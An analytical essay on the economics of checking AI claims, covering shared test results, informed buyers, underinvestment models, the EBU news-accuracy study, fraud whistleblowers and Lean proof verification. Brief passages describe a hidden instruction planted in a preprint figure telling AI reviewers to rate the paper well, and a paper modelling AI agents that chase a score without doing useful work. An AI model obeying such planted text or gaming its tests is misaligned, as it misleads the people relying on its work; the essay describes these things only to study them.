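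A low *s* can also make a good subsidy harmful. The half-price subsidy raised the customer's testing from nine days to almost 30, and the extra testing costs about 41,500 dollars in total. It brings benefits of about 98,000 dollars if all the findings spread, but only about 36,300 if a tenth of their value reaches other companies. Raising *s* from 0.1 to 0.2 would give the other companies another 8,400 dollars in benefits without any more testing. To release its results, the customer might need only a few days to write them up and a lawyer's opinion, but somebody else would have to pay because the customer would gain nothing from releasing them.

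Secrecy also changes what smaller customers do. When *s* is 1, the customer with F = 0.1 receives results worth 12,000 dollars to it and does no testing. If none of the results reached it, it would spend 2,000 dollars on one day of its own testing, which would be worth 4,000 dollars to it. It would probably find the same common faults that the larger customer found on its first day. There would be less free riding, but the small customer would be 10,000 dollars worse off.

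### When a test holds for someone else

A finding that reaches other users may not apply to them. Reproducible faults are the most likely to apply. If one customer shows that a product reveals other people's files, everyone who uses the product has reason to worry. A passed test is harder for other users to rely on, because a model that passes in English may fail in a language that made up much less of its training text.

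A model's error rate depends on the mix of cases. Suppose a model detects 80% of sepsis cases in patients over 65 and 50% in younger ones. At a hospital where 80% of septic patients are over 65, it will detect 74% of all cases. At another, where only 30% are over 65, it will detect 59%. The second hospital will expect too much if the first publishes only the 74%, but it can work out the 59% from its own records if the first publishes the rate for each age group. This calculation assumes that the hospitals differ only in their patients' ages. If nurses at the second hospital enter test results several hours later, the model may do worse there at every age.

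The share of alerts that are false also depends on how common the illness is. If a model detects 60% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients, then in a hospital where 6.6% of patients have sepsis, about 30% of those it flags will have it. In a hospital where only 2% of patients have sepsis, that share falls to about 11%.

New versions make old results less reliable, but a user doesn't have to start again each time. Asking the new version 100 of the original questions would usually detect a rise in the error rate from 9% to 18%, but would probably miss a rise to 11%. Comparing the two versions' answers question by question is more sensitive because it shows which answers have changed. Other users can run either check only if the original tester shares the questions, which is another disadvantage of keeping them secret.

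Each company also adds its own instructions, search tools and filters to a model. A published test is therefore much more useful if it lists these additions along with the score, the model version, the date, the language and the kinds of case tested. Readers whose circumstances differ can still use the test to decide what to try first.

### Can a few careful buyers protect the rest?

Users may also benefit from other people's checking without learning the results. Schwartz and Wilde (1979), in *Intervening in Markets on the Basis of Imperfect Information*, argued that sellers who compete for careful buyers often have to offer everyone else the same deal, because they cannot tell who is careful. Lawyers and economists call this the informed-minority argument, and many have used it to oppose regulating the small print in consumer contracts.

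Their main example is a market for clothes dryers. A dryer costs a shop 200 dollars and sells for 400, and the difference covers the shop's fixed costs, including a normal return for its owner. No buyer will pay more than 500. A shop that raises its price to 500 makes 300 dollars on each dryer instead of 200, but it sells only to people who visit no other shop. If a third of buyers compare prices, the shop keeps two thirds of its customers and earns the same as before. So when at least a third compare, no shop gains by charging more, and buyers who don't compare also get the lower price. Schwartz and Wilde cited surveys in which at least 35% of buyers of such appliances had visited two or more shops. If too few buyers compare, some shops charge more and profit from those who don't.

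The required share depends on costs, but people who applied the idea often guessed it. Senator Paul Douglas, who championed a US law on disclosing interest rates, thought that 10% of borrowers could police the market. A national commission put the figure between a third and a half. According to Schwartz and Wilde, neither justified the estimate.

The argument also holds only if careful buyers want roughly what other buyers want. Programmers who test how well a chatbot writes code may not care how it answers questions about medicines. Buyers must be able to judge what they buy, too. They can compare the price of a dryer before they buy it and learn the taste of a brand of milk within a week, but a driver may never know whether a repair to her car was necessary. Schwartz and Wilde acknowledged that no model of this kind covered purchases like the repair. Many AI answers are like the repair,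 because a user who follows bad advice may never connect the advice with what happens later.

Finally, careful buyers protect the rest only if sellers cannot treat the two groups differently. Suppose half of a shop's 100 customers can recognise a good widget. If the shop puts out 50 good widgets and 50 bad ones, the other customers choose at random and take some of the good ones, leaving too few for the careful customers. The shop then risks losing its careful customers, and adding a few more good widgets is not enough because careless customers take some of those too. A car dealer talks to each buyer, so he can more easily treat careful buyers differently.

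An AI developer is in some ways closer to the car dealer. It knows which account sends each question, and it can sell large customers a better model or more computing time. A bank that pays for the better product has little reason to complain about errors in the cheaper one.

### How many people read the small print

*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2009) tested whether an informed minority exists among people who buy software online. The study followed 45,091 American households that visited the websites of 66 software companies in January 2007. The households had agreed to install a program that recorded every page they opened and how long they stayed on it. The study left out companies that made buyers agree to the licence at the checkout, so everyone in the sample who opened a licence had chosen to.

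The records did not show who intended to buy, so the researchers used three definitions of a shopper: someone who opened at least two pages on a company's site, opened at least five, or began to check out. On every definition, only 0.1% to 0.2% of shoppers opened the licence for at least a second. On average, these shoppers spent too little time on it to read more than a small part. The published version, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), covers 48,154 monthly visitors and 90 companies and again finds that one or two in every 1,000 shoppers open the licence. Since looking up a licence takes so little effort, the paper concludes that people are mainly put off by the work of reading and understanding it.

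Bakos and colleagues also estimated what it would cost a company to add one term that favours buyers, a promise of maintenance and support. By their estimate, a company would do better to lose every shopper who read the licence than to make this promise. They thought this would probably remain true even if ten to a hundred times as many shoppers read it.

Readers may not have put much pressure on sellers anyway. Marotta-Wurgler's *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* found that displaying a licence more prominently had little effect on how many people read it, and that people who read it were just as likely to buy when the terms were one-sided. Public Citizen's *Marotta-Wurgler & Taylor on Changes in Consumer Standard Form Contracts* summarises a study of 264 consumer software licences, which on average became longer and more favourable to sellers between 2003 and 2010.

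Even so, not all sellers imposed the harshest terms the law allowed. Bakos and colleagues suggest that concern for reputation may restrain sellers, but their data could not test this. *Consumer Activism* (2020) starts from the same puzzle but considers a "crusading minority" rather than the informed minority. The heavy users of Claude Code who complained in public fit that description well.

Licences are also an extreme case because they matter only when something goes wrong, whereas a chatbot's users see its answers every day, and far more than 0.2% of them open a source. But a user who finds an error this way puts pressure on the developer only if she complains or pays a competitor instead.

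Her influence then depends on how much money that is. Suppose a developer makes a monthly profit of 10 dollars per subscriber and could cut costs by making its model reason less. If 0.2% of subscribers noticed and left, and they spent an average amount, the change would be profitable if it saved more than about two cents per subscriber each month. If those subscribers brought in a fifth of the profit, it would have to save more than about two dollars. A few large customers could therefore protect millions of small ones, provided the developer has to give them all the same model.

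### Do companies check too little?

Two economics papers from 2026 give different answers, mainly because they make different assumptions about how one company's checking affects others. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* models a very large number of companies that use AI agents and choose how much to verify. Verification becomes more expensive as a company does more of it, but every company's efforts add to a common stock of tools, precedents and safety knowledge that makes verification easier for all. Each company bears only a fraction of the harm that its unverified AI causes. The smaller that fraction, the less the company verifies, and if it is zero, the company does not verify at all.

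This fraction works much like Olson's F, but no company in the model is large enough to make the group privileged. The model therefore cannot show how much a customer with a concentrated stake would contribute. The paper's main remedy is to make companies liable for more of the harm, which raises the fraction for everyone.

The paper then advises companies to rent general AI models and keep their knowledge of when to reject the output strictly private, which would reduce the common stock. It expects the models to become cheap and widely available, so that this knowledge becomes a company's lasting advantage. The knowledge includes an expert's corrections to a draft, a senior engineer's reasons for blocking a release and records of near misses. In effect, the paper's model of underinvestment sets *s* at 1, while its business advice pushes *s* towards 0. Both could hold if testing tools spread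 and records of failures do not, but the paper measures neither.

The paper also describes much of the private knowledge as specific to one company. If so, publishing it would help other companies less than the paper's case for public funding suggests. A bank's list of the clauses AI misread in its contracts may be nearly useless to a hospital. The common formats the paper proposes for audits and incident reports would help readers pick out the failures that apply to them. The paper also favours models that anyone can download, since outsiders can test a safety claim on them without the developer's permission.

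*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* finds that owners do not always buy too little verification. Its model assumes many small, identical firms and a fixed number of workers. Each firm gives computing capacity to an AI agent whose goals include both the firm's profit and a score it can earn without doing useful work, such as by passing a test without solving the underlying problem. The owner can pay for checks, such as hidden tests, that make the agent less inclined to pursue the score.

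When all firms check more, their agents do more useful work, so the firms want more workers and wages rise. Higher wages make the agents' useful work less profitable, and the agents shift some effort back to maximizing their score. Suppose each owner pays the value of nine hours of useful computing for a check, expecting to recover ten hours. If all the owners do this and each recovers only seven, they have all spent too much. This effect depends on the fixed workforce and would shrink if firms could hire more people without raising wages.

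If chasing the score also raises the risk of a loss that hits the whole economy, the benefit of reducing that risk may or may not outweigh the wage effect. The paper's more practical finding is that when such a risk exists, moving a little money from AI capacity to verification raises welfare, even where adding verification alone would not. The paper's plausible figures for the risk come from four language models. Their central answers implied a chance of between 0.1% and 1.3% a year, but these figures are not measurements of the real economy.

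In this model, no firm learns from another firm's tests, so *s* is zero by assumption, apart from effects through wages and the common risk. The model therefore fits an accountant checking a report for her own client better than it fits a hospital exposing a fault in an AI model that hundreds of others use. Both papers could apply to the same company, which might spend too much on policing its own AI agents and too little on finding and reporting faults in the AI model it shares with other users.

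## What nobody with a large stake checks

Publicity cannot help when nobody has made the finding. An AI claim goes unchecked when no party's share of the benefit, plus any private return, exceeds the cost of the check (that is, when no party meets the condition F × V + R > C). This can happen when the harm is spread thinly over many people, appears slowly or is impossible to trace, when the people harmed have little money or legal standing, or when the error benefits the party best able to find it.

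### Errors that are not worth anyone's while

Suppose a chatbot misstates the rules of a welfare benefit, and 200,000 claimants lose 40 dollars each. A test that would have exposed the error might cost 20,000 dollars. That is far less than their combined loss of 8 million dollars, but it is 500 times what any one claimant loses, so none of them would gain by paying for the test alone.

The harm from wrong answers about the news can be hard to price. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to test AI assistants' answers about the news. Its report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), found that when asked how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, the assistants gave answers with significant problems 47% of the time, even without counting faulty sources. Few people who ask that question would lose money because of a wrong answer.

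In other cases the party best placed to check would lose from the result, which makes R negative. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misled into believing he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The error was discovered because the airline refused to pay. If the chatbot had wrongly told passengers there was no discount, many would have paid the full fare without complaint, and the airline would have had little reason to look for the mistake.

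Some people create errors that favour them. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes an instruction that Nick Brown, who investigates faulty research, found hidden in a figure in a preprint. It was written in tiny letters the same colour as the graph and told any AI system to give the paper a "balanced but ultimately good review". An author who hides such an instruction benefits if a reviewer's AI obeys it, and the reviewer may not want to admit having used AI. Rival developers also have a reason to ignore faults that their own models share, and the winner of an uncontested court case has no reason to check its own citations.

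False references in medical research can cause harm that is slow and hard to trace. A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, using AI to separate invented references from badly formatted ones. Retraction Watch reports that about one paper in 277 cited a work that did not exist in the first seven weeks of 2026, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 2,828 in 2023. If a doctor relies on a claim supported only by an invented reference, the patient will probably never learn about the reference.

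An invented citation in a legal brief is the same kind of error, but an opposing lawyer can win an argument by exposing it. Scientific papers usually have no such opponent, and the editors who might catch the error can make it themselves. In May 2026 the editors of a journal on higher education published an editorial in which at least nine of the 31 references did not exist or listed the wrong journal or authors. The publisher retracted it in November because the editors could not explain the errors.

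The condition also measures stakes in money. A mistake that costs a family 50 dollars justifies the same amount of private checking whether the family is rich or poor, although it does a poor family more harm. The developer also loses less if a customer on a free plan leaves than if a bank does. Small independent hospitals have a milder version of this problem.

AI answers tend to be tested in languages where someone has the money to test them. The broadcasters' study covered 14 languages, because a broadcaster in each country had journalists who could rate the answers. These included Georgian and Lithuanian, which have only a few million speakers each, but not Hindi, Arabic, Bengali or Swahili, which have many times more. The EBU found high error rates in every language it tested, so there is little reason to expect lower rates in the others.

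### Broadcasters who tested answers about the news

The study involved 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries. Most of them depend largely on licence fees or public money, so the public paid for much of the work. In late May and early June 2025, each broadcaster put the same 30 questions, drawn from ones audiences had asked, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

Journalists from the broadcasters rated 2,709 answers. They checked whether each answer was accurate, whether its sources supported it, and whether it separated opinion from fact. They also looked for missing context and for slanted wording that the assistant had added to a broadcaster's report.

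| Assistant | Answers with a significant problem of any kind | Answers with a significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Gemini accounts for much of the headline figure of 45%, which would be about 34% for the other three assistants alone. In one answer, Gemini used a satirical Radio France segment as evidence about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and linked to a Telegraph video that did not contain the information.

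Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers, which probably matters more than the 45% to a reader who never opens the sources. Simple questions got the best answers. Significant problems other than sourcing affected 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, compared with 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war.

The broadcasters had a clear stake in the result. The BBC may lose trust when an assistant attributes a false statement to it. In the UK, 42% of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. Publishers also lose visitors when people read only the summary. The report recommends more control over how AI companies use news, and that regulators consider how easily people can find public broadcasters' work.

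The broadcasters' stake affected what they measured. Each question began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which most people would not do. This helped the broadcasters see how assistants handle their journalism, but it may have produced sourcing errors that an ordinary question would not. The journalists were also rating products that compete with their employers for readers, which gives some reason to doubt borderline ratings, though anyone can check a clear error such as a link to the wrong video.

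The broadcasters' stake also limited them to testing answers about news and current affairs, so their results don't show whether the same assistants give sound advice on debts or medicines. They found significant problems other than sourcing in 40% of answers about whether Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, was a dictator, but none of their criteria measured whether errors across many answers favoured one political side. A political party has reason to measure that, but it gains only by exposing slant against itself.

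The assistants had improved since the BBC's first study, published in February 2025. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%. The study cannot show whether the first round of criticism caused any of the improvement. According to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the EBU wants to repeat the research regularly and is pressing regulators to enforce existing laws.

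### Who exposes corporate fraud

A study of corporate fraud gives a better idea of how much people without a large financial stake find. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to work out who first revealed each one.

| Who brought the fraud to light | Share of cases |
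|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Stock analysts | about 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Regulators of the company's industry | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

Employees, journalists and industry regulators together exposed 43% of the frauds. Shareholders, whose money was at risk, and law firms, which could earn large fees from a suit, exposed 6%. The table leaves out short sellers, who profit when a share price falls but have no reason to identify themselves as the source.

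Dyck and colleagues attribute much of this to how hard information is to get. An employee may come across a fraud while doing her job, whereas an outside investor has to search for it. The employee's C in the condition for checking alone is therefore close to zero, and she doesn't need a large F or R. Christopher Rudge was in a similar position when he recognised a false book title in Deloitte's report. Access to inside information raised an actor's chance of detecting a fraud by 15 percentage points. This advantage disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements, perhaps because a big enough fraud makes searching worthwhile for outsiders.

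Money still influenced whether employees reported fraud. Under a federal law, people who report fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of what it recovers. Employees exposed 41% of frauds in health care, where the government pays many of the bills, compared with 14% in other industries. Successful claimants in the study received an average of $46.7 million each, so some employees had a large stake. An engineer who knows that her company exaggerates a chatbot's accuracy will seldom qualify for such a reward if the company deceived only ordinary users.

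An employee who speaks up may also suffer badly for it. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, she was allegedly fired, quit under pressure or saw her job change significantly. Auditors who exposed a client were more likely to lose it. Journalists who broke a fraud story, however, were more likely than comparable colleagues to find a better job. They seem to have concentrated on big cases, because their share of cases rises to 24% when larger settlements are given more weight.

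A change in auditors' professional duties also seems to have helped. After new auditing standards took effect in 2002, the share of frauds that auditors exposed rose from 6% to 24%, although the Enron and WorldCom scandals had also made auditors more cautious. Legal protection for whistleblowers at about the same time had no detectable effect.

The study probably overstates how well people without a large stake would check AI. It includes only frauds that somebody found, all drawn from shareholder lawsuits, so each one had hurt investors enough to attract a lawyer. A chatbot that gives thousands of people slightly wrong advice about their benefits would never appear in such a sample.

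### Volunteers, academics and foundations

Even so, people who stood to gain little money have found many of the faults in AI claims. Thomas Bloom corrected OpenAI about the Erdős problems, and a forum contributor audited SWE-Bench Pro before any developer did. Such people check claims because they know the subject, enjoy the work or want their colleagues' respect. They seem the best answer to the worry that too much goes unchecked when nobody has a large stake in it.

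Researchers without a large stake in a claim can still find problems with it, as they did with a psychology paper from April 2026. Its sole author, the chief executive of an AI company, described a survey of 1,923 adults on how using AI affects confidence at work. The American Psychological Association published and promoted the paper, and *Time* covered it. Sandra Grinschgl, a researcher at the University of Bern, then noticed that the bars in a chart did not match the numbers labeling them. She raised the problem on a public website and enlisted two colleagues, who helped identify other problems. The journal retracted the paper after the author refused to share his data with the editors, according to Retraction Watch.

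Grinschgl needed only the published chart to raise doubts, but she had no power to demand the data. The journal had that power because it could withdraw the paper. A volunteer who suspects that a developer's accuracy figure is wrong usually can't turn to an institution with similar power.

Foundations can pay for work that volunteers find too expensive or dull, even if the foundations don't benefit from it themselves. But they must choose subjects, and their donors may care more about dangerous capabilities than about a chatbot's advice on housing benefit. Academics also prefer prominent subjects, since a study of a famous model is easier to publish than another repetition of an old test in Lithuanian.

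### What cheaper checking would change

AI could make checking so cheap that large stakes matter less. Suppose AI cut the cost of a day's checking in the worked example from 2,000 dollars to 200. The customer with F = 0.3 would then buy 900 days instead of nine. The ideal amount for the group would rise from 100 days to 10,000, so the customer would still provide only 9% of it, but the group would be far better off.

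For the welfare claimants, the cost of a test would have to fall from 20,000 dollars to less than 40, which is conceivable if an AI agent can compare a chatbot's answers with the official rules. Lower costs help less when nobody can trace the harm, because a claimant who doesn't know that she lost money won't spend even 40 dollars on a test. Lower costs don't help at all when a company would lose more from the finding than it would gain, because even a free test would leave it worse off.

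Mathematics is a favourable test of the argument because a computer can verify a complete proof. Mathematicians write the theorem and proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small trusted program checks every step. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) explains that any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can now check results this way. *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, by Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, provides prompts for papers of up to 150 pages that rely only on their own arguments and Lean's standard library. A mathematician who uses these prompts on her own paper gets most of the benefit herself.

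OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts in October 2026. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a formal mathematics blog, reports that about 45% came with some Lean code. Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that about half were unverified at release. The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew the next day had no Lean code. This is only weak evidence that Lean helps, because all three depended on the same sign error, and a single error was more likely than not to fall among the manuscripts without code. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing some proofs and correcting or clarifying some statements.

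A Lean proof establishes only its formal statement, so someone still has to confirm that the statement matches the paper. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, so a careless version is false because a, b and c can all be zero. Lean would reject any proof of it. A different slip might produce a statement that is true but easier to prove than the intended one, and Lean would accept a proof of it.

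Of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, around 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. Xena sees no reason to expect the other results to fail such tests, and nothing prevents people from running them, but five weeks after the release nobody had done so systematically.

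Some of the remaining obstacles to checking are hard to avoid. A reader may have to understand thousands of lines of definitions to interpret a theorem's formal statement. Running the code can also require unusual equipment. When Anthropic asked the blog's author, an independent checker, to examine its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he had to rely on the company to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores.

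AI can also help find errors in ordinary written proofs. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes OSVerify, a Stanford tool in which one AI process looks for possible errors and another decides whether each is real and serious. The researchers split the work this way because a model judges a specific objection better than a whole proof. The first process also examines the proof in smaller and smaller parts, so that it overlooks fewer errors. The researchers tried OSVerify on 11 OpenAI preprints, and in all of them it found mistakes that OpenAI's internal models had missed.

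How a claim is checked can matter more than which model checks it. Liu, who helped develop OSVerify, reports that 12 rounds of review with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found nothing wrong in a number theory paper, while OSVerify found an error using the older GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that has its best model check its own work may therefore have less reason to trust the result than it expects.

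Nie and colleagues also estimated how much expert time the tool saves. They used deliberately weak models, to imitate proofs that are too hard for the checker to produce itself, and allowed the filter to reject 5% of valid proofs by mistake. If one proof in 20 is valid, their results on research-level problems imply the following amounts of reading:

| Filter | Proofs an expert reads for each valid one found |
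|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| One model votes repeatedly on the whole proof | about 14 |
| OSVerify | about 9 |

This would more than halve the expert's work, but she would still read eight bad proofs for each good one. Stronger models should improve on these figures.

AI can also find mistakes in work that people have already checked. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 formal statements that mathematicians had written and reviewed by hand. AI audits found mistakes in 11 of them, as well as missing assumptions in seven of the original papers. In *KAPPA* (2026), AI agents using Lean found the published errors in three statistics papers and raised no false alarms. However, the researchers had chosen papers they knew contained errors, and the models could have seen two of the three corrections during training.

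Cheaper tools do not ensure that anyone will use them on obscure results, which might go years without a careful check. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, used AI to look for new methods in 38 of OpenAI's 372 families of results. Xie chose them for the prominence of their problems, which made sense for that purpose but left out the other 334. OpenAI's work on the famous Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, quickly attracted scrutiny. As *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) recounts, three researchers argued that parts of the written proof did not match the Lean version, though they did not claim that the proof was wrong.

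### Directing people to neglected work

*AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (Zong and Zhang, 2026) proposes a way to correct this bias in scientific research. Researchers already check parts of papers when they teach them or build on them, but mostly keep the results to themselves. A shared system would record who checked which claim, in which version and how thoroughly. An entry could be anything from a short note about one step of a proof to an independent replication. Contributors would enter their judgment before seeing anyone else's, to keep them from simply following one another.

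The system would also suggest what to check next. Its illustrative priority score multiplies six estimates and divides the result by the expected cost:

- how well the checker's skills fit the task
- how uncertain the claim is
- how much depends on its being true
- how little attention it has received
- how independent the checker is
- how much the proposed check would add

The score is based on a claim's value to everyone, whereas a private party would count only its own share, so a checker using the score could end up working on a theorem that no company cares about. Suppose a famous result has a value of 10 and a neglectedness of 1, while an obscure one has a value of 2 and a neglectedness of 8. Other things being equal, the obscure result scores 16 and the famous one 10.

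The estimates would be rough, and multiplying them compounds the errors. If all seven, including the cost, were off by a factor of two and every error pushed the score the same way, the score would be 128 times too high or too low. Small differences in rank should therefore count for little. Zong and Zhang want pilot projects to test whether the scores predict how useful a check turns out to be.

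They also consider the objection that a public record could make worthless papers look respectable, even if it labels them "unverified". They would admit papers without promising that an expert will read them, and show clearly when no qualified person has. They accept that a proof, a survey and a piece of software need different standards.

Researchers need an incentive to follow a recommendation, so the proposal would make each check citable and tie the credit to its quality and depth. This would reward academics, but a careful check of an obscure paper may earn few citations, so some of the old bias toward well-known papers could return. Funders could counter this by paying more for work with a high priority score.

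The proposal covers research, where the claims are public and many readers have the skills to test them. Chatbot answers about benefits or medicines are harder to collect because they appear in private conversations and change with the wording of the question. A similar system for these answers would need users willing to share their conversations, or testers who ask realistic questions in many languages. It would also need someone to pay people who know the local rules well enough to recognise a wrong answer.
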